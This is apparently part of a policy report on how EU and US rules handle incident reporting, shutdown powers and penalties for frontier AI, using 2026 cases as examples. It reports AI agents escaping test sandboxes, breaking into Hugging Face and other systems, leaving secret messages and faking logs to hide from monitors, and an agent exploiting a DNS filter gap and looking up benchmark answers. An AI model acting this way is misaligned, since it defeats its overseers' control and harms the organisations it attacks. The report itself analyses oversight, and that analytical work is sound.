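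Compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI is recent. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required it, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | "Serious incident": death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Nothing automatically; reports are confidential |
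| Code of Practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | As above | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for the other harms | Nothing automatically; reports are confidential |
| SB 53 | "Critical safety incident": four kinds, most of which require a death or injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly anonymised summary |
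| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Essentially the same as SB 53 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Reports go to officials |
| SB 315 (from January 2027) | Essentially the same as SB 53 | Illinois's emergency management agency | 72 hours | Reports go to officials |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Includes theft of weights, loss of control, and deception that materially increases catastrophic risk | Under secretary of commerce for AI security | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Reports go to officials |

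### How the definitions differ

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced by DLA Piper (2025), covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the listed harms. The firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. If an AI agent locked a hospital's records and staff restored them from a backup three days later, the disruption would clearly be serious, but the developer could argue that it was not irreversible.

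For frontier models, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to report only "relevant information" about the incident and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission began consulting on guidance about serious incidents in September 2025, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) shows that the draft concerns Article 73, which applies to high-risk systems such as hiring tools.

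Developers that have signed the Code have specific reporting deadlines, which run from the moment they become aware of their model's involvement. These include two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer can't wait until it is certain, because the two-day deadline also covers disruption it reasonably suspects its model caused (ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025)).

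A first report written within two days will often be incomplete, so the developer must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the reports' contents, including the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

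SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more narrowly, as one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

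Under SB 53, only the fourth kind of incident can arise before anyone is harmed. The theft of a frontier model's weights would be a major security failure, but the developer need not report it until someone is hurt. The EU's Code treats the same theft as a serious cybersecurity breach and requires a report within five days.

A report under SB 53 must describe the incident and give its date. The Office of Emergency Services can share the report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the public can't obtain it under the state's records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The office will instead publish anonymised totals every year, starting in 2027.

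California can also accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if that rule is at least substantially equivalent. The statutory text at Counsel Stack doesn't require the federal rule to send reports to California. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with reports going only to the federal government, California could simplify reporting for developers by accepting the federal rule, but it might no longer receive incident reports directly.

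New York and Illinois shortened the deadline to 72 hours but kept essentially the same definition of a reportable incident, so the change makes no difference to incidents that the definition excludes. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

Companies have also made their own promises. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed further cases of "misalignment", its term for a model taking unexpected actions, and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. None of the White House Accord's four layers of control includes an incident report to the government or the public.

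### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. It began on 9 July 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, and OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face itself to 11–13 July. About 1,200 agents found a message board they were not supposed to have, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruders and found no effect on other models, datasets or packages that its customers use.

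Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The company informed the Commission and then announced its role publicly in late July. In August it published the report and let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, conduct a limited investigation.

The deadlines below assume that the clock started on 20 July.

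| Rule | Was a report due? | By when, if so | What OpenAI filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code | Disputed | 25 July under the Code's five-day limit | A notification to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | No, according to the state | 4 August | No publicly known report |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | No; not yet in force, and the definition is essentially California's | 23 July | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | No, because it is only a bill; as law, possibly | 23 July | Nothing |

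European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic told them about their incidents before going public, according to a Reuters report carried by Financial Express. The officials gave no date, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI met the five-day limit. They described the contacts as bilateral and said they were still waiting for more information. An early call or short notice can be very useful to a regulator, but the Code eventually requires a full account of causes and corrections.

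Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). The office added in a statement that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". OpenAI may have filed a voluntary report, but outsiders couldn't tell because SB 53 keeps such reports confidential.

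Snow's conclusion is easy to follow for the parts of the definition that require a death or injury, but more debatable for deception. According to METR's investigation, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive, so the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception does not obviously apply. The remaining issue is whether the agents' conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could say that a break-in with limited damage falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. A regulator could reply that hundreds of agents that hide their work from their developer would be very dangerous with a different target. SB 53 sets no test for choosing between these views.

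If agents left a test environment and attacked another company, whether the FRONTIER Act would require a report would depend mostly on whether the incident counted as "loss of control", a term the bill does not define.

### Does the AI Act apply to a model still in testing?

*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers say the Act does not cover the summer's test incidents because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. On their reading, OpenAI's notification was voluntary. A Commission official disagrees, and told Euronews that the Act can apply once a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

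The lawyers' reading of the text is simpler. An evaluation inside a company is an ordinary example of testing, and nothing in the text ends the exemption if the test goes wrong. The exemption does exclude tests in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems. But OpenAI had planned a closed test, and it would be odd to treat an accident as a decision to test in public.

The official's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, since Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development. The Code's recitals refer to the whole lifecycle, including development before release, although a voluntary code can't extend the law it is based on. If the lawyers are right, a developer might have to report a break-in the day after release but not one the day before. The earlier break-in could easily be worse, since developers often test new models without their usual safeguards.

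Even on the official's reading, the Commission would have to show an effect on the EU market. European developers use Hugging Face, but the company found that the intruders left other customer-facing material alone, which makes the effect harder to prove. A break-in at a European hospital would be a much clearer case.

The official's approach is also weak on prevention. If the Act begins to apply when a model escapes, it can require the developer to report the escape, but it can hardly require a better sandbox beforehand. To require preventive measures, the Commission would have to argue more broadly that Article 55 covers development from the start.

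The reporting duties may depend largely on which models were involved. Two OpenAI models took part, and the exemption does not cover a model once it is on sale. A developer that tests a new model together with one already on the European market could therefore have reporting duties for the older model, even if a court finds the newer one exempt.

Even if the Act applies, the intrusion must be reported only if it counts as a serious incident. Fischer and Presta doubt that it does, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they aren't binding.

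*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, Lawfare, 19 October 2026) concluded that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An agent might, for example, enter a company's network, read some technical files and leave without damaging anything or touching personal data. None of the Act's four harms would have occurred, although the developer would have lost control of its agent much as in the Hugging Face incident. A developer that had signed the Code would still have to report the intrusion if the breach was serious, but one that hadn't could more easily argue that it had nothing to report.

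### RubyGems and other unreported cases

Independent security researchers reported on 11 September that in May 2026 OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry where programmers download software. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A Commission spokesperson then told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal incident report.

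OpenAI disputes part of this account. It said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit flaws. If that is correct, there may have been no breach to report. But if companies had to act only on allegations they had confirmed themselves, they could often avoid reporting. If the researchers' findings gave OpenAI reason to suspect a serious breach as soon as they appeared, its first report would have been due on 16 September under the Code's five-day limit, two days before Euractiv published the Commission's confirmation.

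OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents took over a German-language website and used it as a makeshift discussion forum. Reuters revealed the case in early September, but it also dated from May. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report serious incidents rather narrowly, since the one incident it did report appears to be the most serious. This is plausible, though the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be. The Commission had already warned developers that month to take incident reporting seriously.

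Outside Europe, companies have sometimes told the people affected very late, and Fischer and Presta describe two cases. OpenAI waited a month to inform Australia's government that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its own investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

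A company has good reason to investigate before reporting, since its early findings may be wrong and could alarm people needlessly. But if it says nothing for a month, the victim won't know to check its own systems or change its passwords. The Code's short first report, followed by updates, handles this better than a single deadline for a finished account.

### What the Commission has asked

The AI Office had already sent developers general information requests in August. On 14 October, Euronews reported that the office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their incidents were insufficient, and had sent both companies separate requests. Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that month that the Commission's requests covered security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

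On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time specifically about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them, according to ECO. Knowing which models were involved could help settle whether the testing exemption applies. Virkkunen said other companies had had incidents too.

In November Virkkunen still described investigations as something that could follow the October requests, though some newspapers had called the requests themselves an investigation. Hardwareluxx, reporting on the requests, noted that the Commission had not found a breach of the Act. The Commission had to ask how many incidents there were. If the reporting duty had worked as a monitoring system, the AI Office could have counted them from its own files.

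### Near misses and unnoticed incidents

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Hugging Face intrusion was a near miss, even though it was a real break-in. If an agent under test reached a hospital's network and the developer stopped it a minute before it locked the patients' records, the developer would learn almost as much about its safeguards as it would from a disaster, but SB 53 probably wouldn't require it to report anything.

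*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends requiring developers to report near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases. Neither the EU's rules nor SB 53 requires such investigations, so the developer decides what outsiders can examine. METR and Redwood could study only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged irregular activity as early as May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

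The main objection to reporting near misses is that officials would receive too many reports. After the Hugging Face case, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found the three break-ins that it disclosed in July. Officials could easily read three reports, but if one run in 100 contained a blocked attempt to leave the sandbox, the review would produce 1,400 more, most of them trivial. Ziosi and colleagues say that California must decide early how to sort information about incidents.

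A sensible rule could require developers to report each case in which an agent enters a system without permission, whatever the damage, and to send only periodic totals for attempts that the sandbox stopped. This would cover the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's three cases without overwhelming the regulator. Officials would still see from the totals if attempts were becoming more frequent.

Incidents that the developer has not noticed are harder to deal with, because every deadline in the table depends on the developer knowing or suspecting something. Anthropic's three cases were already in its records, but no deadline could apply until it went back and looked. A company that monitors its agents badly will therefore find and report fewer incidents, and look safer than a more careful competitor.

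The Code partly addresses this. Signatories must watch news reports, research and incident databases for signs that their models were involved in incidents, and give users and other outsiders a way to report problems. They must also keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, because it may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident. O'Melveny notes that California lets the public report critical safety incidents directly to the state.

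Outsiders can report an attack only if they can tell what attacked them. Hugging Face knew about the break-in four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, and rules on which records developers must keep. Those records also need protection from the agents, because those that attacked Hugging Face had falsified some of their logs.

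GovAI also proposes testing *safe harbours*, which would protect companies that report early and candidly from some of the consequences. This could encourage companies to look for incidents that nobody else has found. The protection should be limited, however, because a developer could candidly report the same sandbox failure four times without fixing it.

A duty to monitor would help more than a shorter deadline. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported in August that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. If California adopted that rule, a developer that failed to monitor its models would be breaking the law even if it had found nothing to report.

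## Who can stop a model, and what does breaking the rules cost?

The European Commission can demand that a developer take a frontier model off the EU market and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. California, New York and Illinois can seek civil penalties, but their frontier laws don't give officials the power to halt a model, and Congress has not created a federal power to do so. Developers themselves decided on all the publicly known training pauses of 2026.

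| Source of the power | Who decides | What it can stop | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Supply of a model in the EU | In force |
| State frontier laws | Nobody | Nothing | California's law is in force; New York's takes effect in January 2027 |
| The Accord | Nobody outside the company | Nothing | In place |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Development, deployment or internal use that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Bill |
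| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | AI systems, after certain catastrophic incidents | Proposal |
| Safety frameworks | The developer | Whatever the developer chooses | In use |

### How the Commission could take a model off the market

The Commission normally begins by requesting information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92. The Commission can then ask for changes under Article 93.

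Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example is on sale in Europe, and a researcher finds a wording that gets past its filters almost every time. The AI Office asks for the developer's latest test results, finds them insufficient and runs its own tests, in which the agent exploits 12 of the 40 programs. These findings could well justify a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", the standard for asking a developer to reduce a risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page.

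The developer might offer to let only vetted security teams use the agent's hacking abilities. The Commission could make that offer legally binding and close the case. If the developer offered nothing useful, the Commission could ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but the terms presumably mean much the same for models. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also stops existing customers from using the product. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could do both by cutting off access from the EU.

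Article 93 lets the Commission "request" these measures. A developer that refuses risks a fine, but the article does not let officials switch off the model themselves.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but it does not mention the heavier duties in Article 55. The Commission therefore seems to need an Article 92 evaluation before it can make a developer strengthen a weak safeguard, and it must consult the member states' board before starting that evaluation. The text does not require an evaluation before the Commission asks a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. In an emergency, the harshest measure could therefore be the quickest to request, provided the Commission can show that it is "necessary and appropriate".

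Withdrawal would also affect companies that had done nothing wrong. A medical chatbot built on the coding agent's underlying model would stop working on the same day. The Commission therefore has good reason to try narrower measures first when it has time.

### Can the Commission act before release?

Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's supply on the market, so they are poorly suited to a model that no customer has. Stan reported in August that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico ruled out testing unless a model escapes.

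The official's version is safer to rely on. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in Europe, so the Commission can ask them questions, and it has asked about incidents in testing. An order to stop training an unreleased model would go well beyond the text of Article 93.

The AI Office might be able to act on the day a model is released, but the developer's model report is normally due that same day, so the Office would have to read it very quickly.

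### What American officials can stop

Among the states, New York comes closest to having the power to stop a model. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, but officials could not use this requirement to stop a dangerous model from a properly registered company. The recommendations to California's governor in November included an emergency shutdown power, which would need new legislation.

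Federal officials can restrict a model with a law written for something else, as they did earlier in 2026 when they placed export controls on two Anthropic models. Such laws work only when they happen to cover the danger. An export control may keep a model from foreign customers, but it does not stop the developer from running the model in an unsafe test in the United States.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would cover that case. According to Crowell & Moring, the order could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The commerce secretary could therefore stop a training run before the model had any customers, which the European Commission probably could not do.

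Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be *able* to obey such an order. Shutting a system down is hard when hundreds of agents run at once, some perhaps on other companies' computers. The bill would allow shutdown orders only after a catastrophic incident, so it would do more to limit a disaster than to prevent one. The two bills would work better together, since an order to halt achieves little if the developer cannot find every running copy.

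Both powers would belong to members of the president's cabinet. In September, President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). His commerce secretary might be very reluctant to sign an emergency order. An independent agency would have more freedom to act, but the president and Congress would have less control over a decision that could cost a company billions of dollars.

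### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in the policy's February 2026 rewrite, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

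Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on without strong safeguards. The least careful companies would then set the pace, while the company that paused would lose influence over the technology and some of its ability to study the newest models.

This argument is reasonable for a pause of a year or more, but much weaker for one of a few weeks, which would barely weaken a leading developer's position. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause briefly and dropped only the open-ended one. The argument also becomes self-fulfilling if every developer adopts it, because each then continues on the grounds that the others won't stop.

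The old pledge was less firm than many people believed, because Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. Because Anthropic made the change publicly, outsiders could at least see that it had dropped the promise.

In dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), Virkkunen says that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also sees a clear danger that competition will push companies to release products without enough testing. Anthropic would probably agree about the pressure, but it concluded that promising to stop unilaterally was the wrong response.

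### The pauses of July to September 2026

| Beginning | Company | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI | Certain frontier training, including some for Astra | Two weeks; until 28 August for a large reinforcement learning run |
| August | OpenAI | Astra and cyber work that did not meet new security rules | Until each piece of work moved to a more secure environment |
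| Summer, after Anthropic's three break-ins | Anthropic | Cyber tests of unreleased models and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments; less for in-house tests |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Until 1 October |

#### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI used the two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion to strengthen its network controls, monitoring and alignment training. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter rules, but held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted one large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

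After the finding in August that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI separately required its strictest security for all work on Astra and on cyber models. Much of that work stopped until staff could move it to a safer environment, and safety and alignment research moved first. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so a capability threshold, rather than an accident, triggered this restriction.

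The government did not order the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans.

#### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers the three break-ins the company disclosed in July and a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. In that case, the institute had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In all of these tests, the models ran with their cyber safeguards deliberately switched off.

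After the three break-ins, Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks, it also paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

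If a pause on outside tests keeps external evaluators from running a model without safeguards, the developer may learn too late what the model can do. Repairing the test environment quickly is better than a long ban on such tests, which could leave everyone less informed about the danger.

#### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web instead of live internet access. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent wrote code to query other search engines, but this failed. It then guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find obscure information, and searched that test's questions for an answer.

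The agent also found a gap in the filter for the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI as saying its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that its monitors would detect any successful attempt.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the pause to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model.) The company decided to restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and running further attack tests on the system. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training program had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour.

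Some reports linked the pause to other incidents. Condon notes that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. Those disclosures may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI gave the gap in the filter as the reason in its own report.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days, which fits a count from the incident on 20 September. If the wider pause began only on 25 September, when OpenAI announced it, most of the work stopped for about six days.

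The company used teams of agents to attack its own defences during this time. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other companies' systems. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

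This is a useful result for so short a pause, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two organisations had not verified the repairs. By then, OpenAI had been training for three weeks.

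#### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The September pause was a separate measure that stopped work inside the company, so its end on 1 October did not by itself clear the model for release to customers.

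OpenAI gave up a planned product here without any regulator telling it to, which counts in favour of letting developers decide when to stop. They see the test results first and can act within hours. But they also decide when to start again, and most of the pauses came only after a model had got out. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. An outside body that had to approve the restart could check the repairs without delaying the decision to stop. It would need staff who understood the systems, because otherwise it could easily stretch a six-day pause to six months for no good reason.

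### What a violation can cost

#### Fines under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the developer, intentionally or negligently, did one of the following:

- broke a relevant provision of the Act;
- failed to answer a request for information or documents, or answered it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
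- refused a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

A developer that took every reasonable precaution and still had an accident should therefore not be fined for the accident itself. A developer that left a model's safeguards off and relied on a barely tested sandbox would have a much weaker defence.

The two limits, 3% of annual turnover and €15 million, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies, so a laboratory with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of its turnover. But the Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, as well as any commitments the developer made under Article 93 or a code of practice.

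The developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine. It can then challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Omnibus added a faster way to put pressure on some companies. The Commission now supervises AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission can impose daily penalties of up to 5% in these cases. These penalties apply to the product under separate articles, and Article 101 does not allow daily penalties for the model itself. The distinction may matter little for a developer with its own chatbot, since the Commission could act against the chatbot rather than the model.

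A draft regulation of 12 October would give the Commission five years to fine companies over such products. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years. The draft does not cover fines over models, which need their own procedural rules under Article 101.

#### Penalties in the United States

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers are liable for it, although smaller developers also have duties under the law.

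New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version. In Illinois, too, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty.

The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that break public promises. Federal law forbids businesses to deceive consumers, and a false statement about safety can count as deception. Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test all its models for hacking abilities, and a hospital buys its coding agent partly for that reason. If the developer had skipped the test, the FTC could bring a case. The case would be harder to make if the developer had openly changed its policy before the sale. The Accord could have a little legal weight for the same reason, because a company that falsely told customers it was following the Accord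 might be deceiving them.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately.

#### A company with $50 billion in turnover

A company with $50 billion in yearly turnover takes in about $137 million a day, or $95,000 a minute.

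| Violation | Maximum | How long the company needs to take in this amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model duties | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| FTC, first deception | Usually no fine | – |
| FTC, violating an order for a year, counted once a day | $19.4 million | 3.4 hours |
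| The Accord | Nothing | – |

California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to match the maximum EU fine. Even a $10 million state penalty would be less than two hours of the developer's turnover.

The FTC's total penalty can far exceed the figure in the table if the agency counts each deceived customer as a separate violation. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier FTC order on privacy. This was about 9% of its revenue the year before, three times the AI Act's limit. A developer already under an FTC order may therefore face a larger penalty from the FTC than from the EU.

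Whether a penalty deters a company depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a new model would bring in 5% of the $50 billion, or about $208 million a month, and proper safety tests would delay it by a month. If the company loses that month's revenue for good, California's penalty would not deter it from skipping the tests, even if the penalty were certain. The maximum European fine would deter it only if the company thought the chance of receiving that fine was at least 14% ($208 million divided by $1.5 billion).

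Companies also care about lawsuits, nervous customers and what their own engineers think, so the calculation exaggerates how tempting a violation is. California's penalty may still matter because a court judgment would make it public that the company had broken its own safety rules. But these pressures are weakest for violations that nobody outside the company is likely to notice. Penalties that rise with turnover would fix the problem of low penalties, but raising the chance of discovery requires more inspections.

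### Enforcement so far

#### The Commission's requests

About three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler dates them to 24 August 2026 and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler represents developers in their dealings with the office and describes the requests' title and contents, and because 29 August was a Saturday.

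One set of requests asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mondaq reports that another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Virkkunen later said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa.

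The documents were titled "Simple request for information". A company asked about an AI product may ignore a simple request, and risks a fine only if it answers with false information. Model developers have no such choice under Article 91 and must supply what the Commission asks for. A developer that relied on the title and didn't answer could have been fined.

Virkkunen told ECO that by 9 November the companies had replied to the first requests and the AI Office was analysing their answers. No fine under Article 101 had become public by early December.

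Four months without a fine is too short a period to show whether the Commission is being lenient, because it first has to collect evidence, hear the company and prepare for a possible court challenge. If the court cancelled a fine, the Commission's authority over every other developer would suffer. An Article 92 evaluation would be a better sign of how serious the Commission is, since it takes less time and would show whether the developers' answers match their models.

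Staff numbers will limit how many cases the AI Office can investigate. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the office's safety unit. Thirty-six skilled people could probably investigate a few serious cases at once, but the office also has to read every developer's model reports and incident notices.

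The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model tests and opened channels for complaints and whistleblower reports. A detailed complaint from a company that builds on a model can give the office enough evidence to open an inquiry, so the office doesn't have to find every problem itself.

#### State and federal inquiries

Virkkunen also told ECO that several US states were investigating the incidents. No state penalty under a frontier AI law has become public. Of the three states, only California had framework rules that applied during 2026, and its emergency officials had already decided that the Hugging Face case did not have to be reported. Investigators could still examine whether OpenAI followed its own published framework, which is a separate duty under SB 53.

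Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, so that case cannot have prompted it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, so he will be advising on federal AI policy while his agency decides whether any of the companies has deceived the public.

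## Which rules have AI companies asked for, and which have they fought?

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask Congress for mandatory rules on frontier models, including independent safety checks. They have differed on whether the government should be able to block a model's release. Of the six companies in the table, only Meta refused the EU's Code of Practice outright.

Companies have also changed their positions quickly. OpenAI opposed California's first frontier AI bill in 2024. In 2025 it asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws, and by September 2026 it was endorsing state bills.

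| Company | EU Code of Practice | US laws and bills |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Cautiously favoured an amended SB 1047; endorsed SB 53; asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one |
| OpenAI | Signed | Opposed SB 1047; welcomed SB 53 once it was law and later asked for additions; backed California's bills on independent assessments and auditors |
| Google | Signed | Opposed SB 1047; has published a blueprint for a federal law |
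| Meta | Refused | Opposed SB 1047; spoke favourably of SB 53 |
| Microsoft | Signed | Asked Congress in 2025 to deal with differing state laws |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported SB 1047; the company sued over Colorado's AI law |
| All six | – | FRONTIER Act: no public position found |

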